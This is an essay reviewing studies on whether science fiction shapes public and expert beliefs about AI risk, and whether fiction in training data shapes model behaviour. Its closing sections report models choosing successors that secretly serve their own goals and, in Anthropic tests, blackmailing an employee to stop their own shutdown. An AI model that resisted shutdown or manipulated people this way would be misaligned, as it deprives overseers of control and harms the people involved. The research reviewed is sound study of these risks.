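Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and critics have accused the campaigners of using film imagery to frighten the public. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this accusation in a survey of 1,000 Americans and reported the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. The survey asked how people felt about letting machines choose targets. Half the respondents read a question about weapons in dry military language, and the other half read one about "lethal robots". Another question, about a campaign for a ban, used either "killer robots" or "autonomous weapons". The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons, and nearly 40 percent were strongly opposed.

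With 500 people in each group, a difference of less than about six percentage points would fall within the margin of error, so the survey could have missed a modest effect. One reader of Carpenter's post worried that "killer robots" makes a serious issue sound like a comic book and helps opponents belittle it. Carpenter replied that the test was designed partly to compare that possibility with the accusation of scaremongering, and that the label had little effect either way. But the label could have frightened some people and made others laugh, and these opposite effects could have cancelled out in the average.

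Carpenter and Kevin Young also studied the influence of the films themselves, and summarised their findings for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered before giving an opinion on autonomous weapons, so that science fiction would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. The reminder had no significant effect overall. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if they had been reminded of it. Only the most devoted viewers showed this pattern.

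The link between viewing and opposition is a correlation. Young and Carpenter did not choose who watched science fiction, so heavy viewers may already have differed from other people in age, politics or interest in technology. People who already distrust machines may also enjoy films about untrustworthy machines. The reminder is better evidence of a cause because the researchers controlled who received it. But it had an effect only in a small group, where chance findings are more common, and it may not have worked by bringing frightening scenes to mind. A long list of films could instead have reminded enthusiasts that they know a lot about robots and made them answer more firmly.

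When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. They gave moral and tactical reasons instead, and Young and Carpenter conclude that the opposition comes mainly from legitimate fears about the weapons. People don't always know what has influenced them, so their explanations are only modest evidence. The survey also measured whether people opposed the weapons, not what they expected the weapons to do, and a person can object to letting machines decide whom to kill without expecting them to rebel.

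Other surveys have linked science fiction to more favourable attitudes. Brewer and colleagues found in 2022 that people who consumed more of it tended to be more supportive of AI. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about two hypothetical technologies, uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. After controlling for factors such as age, education and politics, the amount of science fiction people watched did not directly predict whether they expected either technology, but how immersed they felt while watching did. The link was weak for mind uploading, where fully immersed viewers answered only about a quarter of a point higher, on a scale from 0 to 3, than viewers who felt no immersion. Even this weak link could exist because people who already believe in the technology find films more absorbing.

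### What students pictured and what they expected

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that separates what people imagine about AI from what they expect. It analysed interviews with 60 university students in Budapest, 30 from before the release of ChatGPT and 30 from 2024–25. None studied science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. Interviewers asked each student to imagine a very negative and a very positive future involving AI and robots, regardless of how likely it was. They asked separately what the student expected to happen.

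The students found it easy to describe negative futures, and more than half said these were easier to talk about than positive ones. One student described everything in flames and people running from robots, and guessed that the scene came from a film whose title he didn't know. About a third used a well-known title in place of a whole scenario, as in "Like the Matrix!" Their positive futures were mostly vague or close to the present, with better healthcare, voice-controlled houses and robots that wash the dishes.

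Of the 60 students, 50 mentioned science fiction without being prompted. Eight students said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight (88 percent) had mentioned it, compared with 43 of the other 52 (83 percent). Students who denied the influence were therefore about as likely to bring up science fiction as the others, although eight people are too few for a precise comparison. Some students mentioned films they had never watched. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

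A student who mentions a film has not necessarily been misled by it. *The Terminator* may be the quickest way to describe something the student doesn't expect, especially when the student has been asked about a terrible future with robots. The numbers show that students could readily imagine these plots, but not whether they expected them to happen.

The students expected much milder outcomes. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and only six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Most believed that films exaggerate problems that could occur in a less extreme form. One thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* as soon as the interview began, but decided on reflection that nothing like them would happen. Students who considered very negative futures partly possible typically put them 100 to 200 years away. A few had reacted against the films' gloom by becoming more positive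 about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect.

This does not necessarily contradict Carroll, even though the students pictured disasters vividly and did not expect them. Carroll compared two groups who had imagined different things, while Vicsek and Pinter had no comparison group of students who had grown up without these films. Such students might have thought a disaster even less likely, or they might have taken the idea more seriously because they had not learned to think of it as fiction.

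For the same reason, the interviews can't establish that films caused the contrast between detailed disasters and vague utopias. A world in which everything goes well may be harder to describe than one in which something goes wrong, whatever films a person has watched. One student made a similar point, saying that negative stories are more common because a future in which everyone is happy offers less drama.

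Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble science fiction plots. They present this as an implication of their findings and did not test it. A student who puts a robot uprising two centuries away may be reacting to the resemblance, or may think the technology will take that long. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to present the same concern with and without the resemblance to science fiction.

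Experience with real AI seems to have made fiction less important to how students thought about AI. In the interviews from 2021–22, several students said they had used nothing more advanced than assistants such as Siri, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas about the future of AI. By 2024–25, many had used ChatGPT or similar systems, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some thought ChatGPT's fluency made the films look more realistic, while others thought it showed how exaggerated the films were. The two rounds involved different students, so some of the change may reflect who took part. The sample was small and limited to young, educated people in one city, so the interviews can't show how common these views are elsewhere.

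### Human-like wording and plain warnings

Critics have long worried that human-like wording, such as saying that the robot in the coffee story "wants" to stay switched on, misleads the public about AI. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 American adults before and after they read several pages about AI. Most read about either large language models or the recommendation systems that services such as Netflix and YouTube use, in a version with human-like wording or one without it. In one passage, readers of the human-like version read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while readers of the other version read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

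Hou and colleagues compared changes in thirteen measures of opinion, including whether people might lose control of AI, who is responsible when it causes harm, and whether it will replace human workers. They used Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios, to compare the hypothesis that the wording has an effect with the hypothesis that it has none. With both kinds of system combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect on twelve of the thirteen measures, including the one about losing control, and was inconclusive on the other.

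This is good evidence that human-like verbs and descriptions make little immediate difference. It is much weaker evidence about the film version of a failure story, because the human-like texts had no characters, secret motives or plots. Hou and colleagues also point out that repeated exposure over months or years could have an effect that wouldn't show up in a single session.

A separate group of 97 people read unedited excerpts from three non-fiction articles about severe dangers from AI. One excerpt warned that AI's capabilities might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers had a less positive view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less confidence in safety testing (about 37). The evidence was inconclusive on whether the excerpts changed their expectations about losing control of AI, the question closest to an AI takeover.

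The analysis of these warnings compared the same readers before and after, without a control group. The question about society stayed the same, but the questions about safety testing changed between the two surveys, which may explain some of the shift in answers about testing. Readers may also have guessed what answer the researchers wanted. The much larger headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi did have comparison groups, and their results point in the same direction. Someone who fears AI and has seen *The Terminator* may therefore have got that fear from the news rather than the film.

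### Making an imagined future feel close

A story about the reader's own life might have more effect than an article. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write such stories. A participant first answers questions about their circumstances. A language model then writes an opening to fit them, predicts how the event would affect the participant, and plans a plot. As the participant continues the story, at each pause the system suggests a few words, which they can accept or ignore.

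Neither of the two preregistered experiments with this system was about AI risk. In one, a study of science funding with 1,007 participants, one group used the system to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of funding cuts. In the other, with 894 participants, one group used it to write about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives. Each experiment had a comparison group that read an expert's story on the same subject and another that used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the difference between people who wrote about the risk and each comparison group, in standard deviations.

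| Subject | Comparison group | Closeness to the issue | Support for policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Read an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | Read an expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.90 | 0.67 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 means the average person who wrote a personal story felt closer to the issue than about 64 percent of those who read the expert's story. For a difference of 0.90, the figure is 82 percent.

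One question about closeness was whether people could clearly imagine how funding cuts would affect them, so these questions largely measured imagination. Neither closeness nor policy support measures how likely people think the event is. A person may support protection against a satellite attack because they now see how much damage it would do, without thinking it any more likely than before.

Policy support rose much more for satellite security than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this may be because people had more settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. The estimated effects were also larger among people who knew less about the subject, though not all of these differences were statistically clear. If the same holds for AI, a vivid failure story will influence someone who has hardly thought about AI more than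 someone who has followed the debate for years.

Specific details made the stories easier to picture but easier to doubt. The 14-month wait was the second most common reason participants gave both for the science funding story working and for it failing. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible, even though participants had helped write these stories. One participant found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

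There is therefore fairly good evidence about what people imagine, but much less about what they expect. Students use films to describe a terrible future with AI, and a few minutes of writing can make an unfamiliar danger feel close. Carroll found that imagining an election result could make it seem more likely, but most of the Hungarian students did not expect the AI disasters they described. None of these researchers randomly assigned people to watch a film about an AI disaster and then asked how likely such a disaster was, so it remains unclear whether these films raise, lower, or have no effect on people's expectations of one.

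## Signs of either bias among AI experts

Experts could be less prone than the public to either bias because they know how AI systems work. They could also be more prone to absurdity bias, because years of working with ordinary systems give them a firmer idea of what is normal. Marcus, Ball and Gomez have compared warnings about AI to science fiction, but this doesn't show how many specialists share the objection or whether it changes their estimates of risk. Surveys and interviews give some indication, although most of them were about something else.

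### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why their views on catastrophic risk differ so much. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10 percent replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that also paid for the survey.

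Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field had drawn from 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. The answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People in the other cluster, the "uncontrollable agent" view, tended to think that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

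The table gives average agreement with four of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

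The clusters are tendencies in the answers, and the respondents did not divide neatly into two camps. Of all respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since a person can think that a risk deserves attention and that other people exaggerate it.

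### Does unfamiliarity explain the doubts?

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to adopt some of the same sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding destruction, because these help with almost any goal. The coffee-fetching agent that disables its off-switch is an example. Among all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, compared with 70 percent of academics.

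The better people knew the term, the less they tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Differences in familiarity would account for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. With 111 respondents, the margin of error runs from about −0.04 to −0.40.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it, and that cartoonish, *Terminator*-like versions of the worry in public debate may be one reason. If so, some experts have rejected only the film version of a failure story, because they never came across another. But the correlation between scepticism and not knowing the literature is poor evidence for this explanation. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence, so the worry could have come before the reading.

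The few safety researchers could also have produced most of the correlation. They know the term because it belongs to their field, and they rarely think the risks are overstated. If their familiarity was about two standard deviations above everyone else's, as it plausibly was, that gap alone would give a correlation of roughly −0.23, even if familiarity was unrelated to opinion among academics and engineers.

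Field also measured familiarity with only one side's ideas. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), hardly any scholarly publications develop the sceptical position systematically, so the paper had to take the arguments it critiques from popular media. People who worry about AI may therefore never have seen a careful case against their view.

Of the nine statements, the one about self-preservation is the closest to a film plot, yet 51 percent of respondents agreed with it, and academics and engineers agreed almost as strongly as safety researchers. This is fairly good evidence that these experts don't reject every claim that sounds like science fiction.

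It could also be a sign of the opposite error. Since 63 percent barely knew the term "instrumental convergence" and 51 percent expected self-preservation drives, at least 14 percent expected the drives while barely knowing the term for the theory behind them. They may have reasoned it out themselves, read the argument under another name, or absorbed the idea from HAL, and their ratings would look the same in each case.

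### Four readings and some complaints

Field then randomly assigned each respondent one of four readings and asked for the same nine ratings again. The first was an excerpt in which Stuart Russell summarises worries about AI. The second came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid, emotional account of the near future. The third was an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies. The fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction.

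The vivid scenario should have made experts less concerned than Russell's argument did if they react against stories, and more concerned if stories easily sway them. Field found no significant difference between the readings. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but they changed their minds only slightly, whatever they read.

The experiment was too small to rule out either effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per reading. Comparing the final answers of two groups that size would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive but could still easily miss a modest effect. The readings differed in author, argument and subject as well as vividness, so even a large difference would have been hard to interpret.

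Some respondents brought up fiction in their own words. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to "eliminate humans like many movies". Another criticised the assigned reading for offering no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field printed only a selection of the answers, so readers can't tell from them how common such complaints were.

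Neither complaint is clearly biased. Someone very worried about AI could also call the film plot a misconception, and Yudkowsky has done so for years. The second respondent's complaint about missing evidence would be a good objection to any forecast, and the remark about drama adds little to it. Other respondents criticised the readings for extending trends naively, comparing this to assuming that transistors can keep shrinking for ever. They identified a specific step they thought was wrong, as a careful critic should.

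None of the nine statements was about strangeness or fiction. Respondents might have thought catastrophic risks were overstated because the risks sound like a film, because the arguments were new to them, or because they had studied the arguments and found a gap. Their answers would have been the same in each case, so the ratings can't separate absurdity bias from unfamiliarity or informed disagreement.

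### What researchers say worries them most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a much larger survey, with 4,260 responses from researchers who had published AI papers, collected in June and July 2024. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent of answers, while 5.1 percent concerned hype and 3.4 percent concerned existential risk.

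O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4 percent figure as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in public debate. It fairly measures what researchers worry about most, but not how many dismiss the risk. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median respondent gave about a 5 percent chance to human extinction or something similar, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The two results are compatible, because someone who puts extinction at 5 percent, perhaps many decades away, may reasonably worry more about fraud happening now. The figure also excludes another 4 percent whose answers came under "alignment and control".

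Two of the published answers refer to fiction. One researcher was not worried about a "HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario" (Skynet is the hostile AI in *The Terminator*), but about people using much stupider AI for their own benefit. Another complained that people overhype AI or treat it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". The first researcher used the films to label a danger they considered less pressing, much as the Hungarian students used *The Matrix* to label a future they didn't expect. It is unclear from the answer whether the resemblance to a film influenced the researcher's judgment.

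About half of the researchers surveyed agreed that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is inevitable, and their main worries differed from those of researchers who disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the top worry for 5 percent of those who agreed and 1 percent of those who disagreed, while hype was the top worry for 2 percent and 10 percent. A researcher who doubts that AGI will come has a good reason not to worry about what it might do, even without finding the worry absurd. But that doubt could itself come from a careful argument or from a feeling that thinking machines belong in novels, and the survey had no question to distinguish the two.

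Another study casts doubt on the idea that experts generally underrate strange possibilities. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to judge short scenarios, ranging from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". On average, the experts thought the scenarios less risky than the public did but more likely, whereas absurdity bias should have lowered their estimates of likelihood. But many of the 71 scenarios were ordinary, so experts could have given high estimates for those about jobs and medicine and still have dismissed the one about hostile AI. Each expert also rated only 15 scenarios, so about 25 experts judged each one.

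Opinion may also have moved since these surveys. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. People can hold this policy preference because they fear extinction, job losses or the power of a few companies.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

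About 90 percent of the people Field contacted did not reply, and their views could differ from those of the people who did. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 researchers, 600 think catastrophic risk is overstated and 400 don't. If 7 percent of the 600 and 15 percent of the 400 answer a survey about AI safety, 42 of the 102 respondents, or 41 percent, will be people who think the risk is overstated. That is close to what Field found, but the true share in this population is 60 percent.

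The opposite could happen if irritated sceptics were more likely to reply. Field mentions the problem and reports results for safety researchers, academics and industry staff separately. This helps with differences between the groups, but not if the more worried academics were more likely to answer. A bigger survey doesn't solve the problem either. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and received 4,260 responses, a rate of about 4 percent.

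Professional interest could lead people who build AI to think it safe, and people paid to work on its dangers to think them serious. Industry staff in Field's survey were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but there were fewer than 20 of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They also rejected more firmly than academics the claim that safety work often wastes time, which simple self-interest would not predict. In the larger survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7 percent versus 4 percent), although their employers may profit from it.

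Differences of opinion between professions can't show whether self-interest influences experts' views, because people choose their jobs partly based on what they already believe. A person convinced that AI could kill everyone is more likely to become a safety researcher and less likely to take a job speeding up AI development. To find out whether experts' salaries changed their beliefs, researchers would need to follow the same people from before they chose a job.

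### A talk at Harvard

If people doubt failure stories mainly because they haven't heard the arguments, hearing those arguments should change their minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a March 2026 Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

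About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Attendees also reported how much they had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate |
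|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The newcomers' estimates moved most. No self-described expert raised their estimate, and only two (20 percent) lowered theirs. If each of those two had been equally likely to move up or down, both would have moved down by chance a quarter of the time.

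Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the possibility that models trained on human writing will understand human values. A simpler explanation is that the experts had already heard most of the arguments and taken them into account. Someone who had stopped listening wouldn't change their estimate either, so the experts' steady estimates aren't evidence of good or bad judgment.

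There was no control group, such as an audience that heard a sceptic or answered the questions twice without hearing a talk. Some newcomers may have raised their estimates because they thought they were expected to, although the survey was anonymous. Both authors took part in the event, and one was promoting his own book, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence. The audience was also unusual, because people who find the subject ridiculous rarely attend such events. Those who came began with an average estimate ten times the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

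Before the talk at Harvard, people who had heard little about AI risk gave estimates similar to those of people who had heard a great deal. After the talk, the more familiar people gave lower estimates than the newcomers. In Field's survey, greater familiarity went with more concern. The link between familiarity and concern evidently depends on who takes part and when they answer, so Field's explanation, unfamiliarity, can't account for doubt in general.

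### Forecasters who examined their disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives much better evidence about informed disagreement. It describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The concerned group were specialists recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement.

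For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than because of the debate.

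The sceptics ended at odds of about 1 to 830 and the concerned group at 1 to 4. A sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach the concerned group's figure. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain a gap of that size here.

Crude absurdity bias doesn't explain the sceptics' views well either. Their median forecast was a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88 percent. They gave a 30 percent chance of a set of terrible outcomes, such as extinction or AI halving the human population, over the next thousand years, compared with the concerned group's 40 percent. One sceptic seemed to take the subject seriously, writing, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

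The groups disagreed mainly about how quickly change would come. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

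The sceptics' assumption is close to the absurdity heuristic and shares its weakness when applied to the next 75 years. The concerned group's comparison with other species is also a judgment by resemblance, because AI systems did not evolve and people design them. Neither assumption depends on films, and the debate could not establish which was the better guide.

Sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which is reasonable when each step is uncertain. But a commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the concerned group made the same kind of argument in reverse, by claiming that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Another commenter asked whether the concerned participants trusted arguments with many steps on every subject or only on AI. If they trusted them only on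 AI, they might have been making an exception for an idea they were attached to.

That commenter also thought the two groups had unequal motives, because safety researchers, if right, may be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving an estimate from 0.1 percent to 2 or 3 percent. This may be true, but superforecasters also have reputations and colleagues. Participants in both groups said they would learn a great deal from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that a trusted peer's change of mind would signal new evidence, rather than that people conform.

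The sceptics said they would change their minds if they saw real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as an independent evaluator finding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But learning whether that happens by 2030 would, on average, close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

Such stubborn disagreement is common in science. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported that either side had changed its beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. The forecasters' failure to converge is therefore not a sign of special irrationality about AI. The project shows that two groups can understand each other's reasons and still make forecasts that differ by a factor of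 more than a hundred. It can't show how common informed disagreement is among experts, because it had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose for their disagreement.

### What researchers read

There is less evidence about whether experts borrow their failure stories from fiction. For *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. They found that literature played a part in how the researchers chose topics and careers, formed communities, explained science to the public, thought about ethics, and imagined the societies that AI might create.

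*Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) gives examples of fiction influencing researchers. One researcher wanted to become an expert in cognitive robotics because of Isaac Asimov's robot stories. William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* led a team working on network technology to think about a "cooler interface", although the team did not get its research ideas from the book. One AI centre named two of its common areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, which another researcher took as a sign that she ought to read them.

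Fiction rarely influenced inventions directly, and some famous examples are legends. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a magazine, though people often credit his fiction. In a real case, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky spent six months trying and failing to design a pulley for the space elevator in one of Clarke's stories.

The interviews are good evidence that fiction influences what some researchers find interesting, but they don't show that it influences how likely researchers think a disaster is. The researchers who used novels to imagine future societies come closest to using fictional evidence. One of their examples was Banks's Culture series, in which vastly intelligent machines mostly look after people, so fiction could make a researcher too hopeful as easily as too fearful. Many interviewees also mentioned *The Terminator* and similar films because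 they had to address them when talking to the public, sometimes to explain why their own work was nothing like the films.

Published papers contain few references to science fiction. Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, searched 5,812 papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people interact with computers. They found the phrase "science fiction" or a variant in 83 papers and judged 52 of these references relevant, fewer than one for every hundred papers searched. Ten of the 52 were about robots or AI. One mentioned HAL's disobedience in a study of how people react when a machine disagrees with them.

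Most of these uses of fiction are harmless. For example, one team drew on the folded space in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* for a way to display distant parts of a large image side by side. Anyone can try the display to see whether it helps, but a story about human extinction can't be tested that way.

Jordan and colleagues suspect these references represent only a fraction of science fiction's influence, but they did not test this. Their search would have missed papers that named *The Terminator* without calling it science fiction, and papers whose authors took an idea from a novel without mentioning it. CHI papers are mostly about interfaces, so the count is weak evidence of how often safety researchers borrow plots from science fiction.

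## When fiction shapes the AI system itself

Fiction can also influence an AI system directly. Companies train language models to predict human writing, including novels, film scripts and essays about machines that turn on people. If a model learns from these works that AIs turn on people, and then does so itself, the works are among the causes of the failure.

A failure story's resemblance to fiction can matter more when the model has learned from that fiction. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 6 percent of situations that resemble the opening of a film about a rogue machine, and in 2 percent of similar situations that don't. A failure story set in the first kind of situation is then three times as likely to come true as the same story set in the second. The film itself is still no evidence that machines rebel. The evidence would be that the model behaves differently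 because of what it learned from such films, which researchers can test.

A model can pick up a fictional AI's motives by imitation, but not the means to act on them. A model that had learned to act like Skynet still couldn't launch missiles it had no access to, and people would still be a poor source of electricity however much science fiction was in the training text.

### From a story to an action

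Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). "Misalignment" here means a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. Turner's main example is a blog post arguing that powerful models will probably have bad goals. He thinks a model trained to predict such a post becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. If so, the failure stories that safety researchers publish could help cause the failures they describe.

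The training text contains scenes like the shutdown story, in which a computer learns that its makers plan to switch it off and fights back. To predict these scenes well, a model has to learn that a character described as an AI often resists at this point. Companies then train the model further to act as a helpful and honest assistant, a stage called post-training. This usually hides the earlier pattern. But if the assistant later meets a situation that resembles those scenes and that its post-training didn't cover, it may continue as the scenes do. An assistant that can only write text would then produce a dramatic paragraph, but one that can send emails or run programs may do what the character would have done.

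This explanation and the coffee calculation predict different behavior. In the coffee calculation, the agent stops resisting when its task is done, and its name is irrelevant. A model that is continuing a story might resist even with no task left, and a different name or wording could change what it does.

Turner proposed measuring the effect in existing models, comparing remedies on small models, and then having a large company try the best ones. He told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

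### Models trained on different accounts of AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and varied only the material about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human characters such as HAL. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus many machine-written documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. These documents showed AIs misbehaving for one model and behaving well in similar situations for the other.

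Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad course of action. They based one question on a passage in *AI 2027* in which an AI system has to design its successor. The model could choose a successor faithful to the developers' goals or one that secretly served the model's own. The added documents covered the situations in questions drawn from articles and similar sources, but not those in questions drawn from textbooks.

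| Training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The last row is strong evidence that descriptions of AI influence how a model answers when it plays an AI. The improvement was just as clear on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't merely memorised answers to particular situations.

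The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. They raised the rate of bad choices by only six points on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook questions. Every question had two options, so random guessing would produce the bad choice half the time, and the 51 percent could reflect confusion as easily as a tendency to misbehave. Tice and colleagues could afford to train each model only once, so they don't know how much the figures would vary between runs.

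Removing the discussion of AI had a larger effect, but this doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter flagged about 9 percent of the training text, including news and technical writing as well as stories. Likewise, some of the added documents were science fiction passages or film summaries, but others were written as research papers, lectures or news articles.

Post-training complicated the results further. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs made the bad choice 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. But the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. In some versions, which introduced the bad examples only late in training,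 the harm did last. It is therefore hard to predict from these experiments whether novels about rogue machines would make a finished model better or worse.

Tice and colleagues also tried fiction on its own. One collection had 5,219 out-of-copyright stories, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind and dependable AI companion. Another had 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special symbol, and the model was later told to act as that character. Both worked much less well than the documents about specific dangers. They point out that most of a long story is about scenery, plot and other characters. The documents also resembled the test questions much more closely than the stories did, which may account for most of the difference.

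All these models were small and far less capable than leading ones, and they chose between two written options instead of carrying out a task. The experiment therefore can't show how a leading model would behave with access to a company's computers.

### Stories about AIs that behave well

Anthropic had already put more capable models in situations where they could act. In tests published in 2025, a model worked for a fictional company and could read and send email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an employee was about to shut it down and found evidence that he was having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown.

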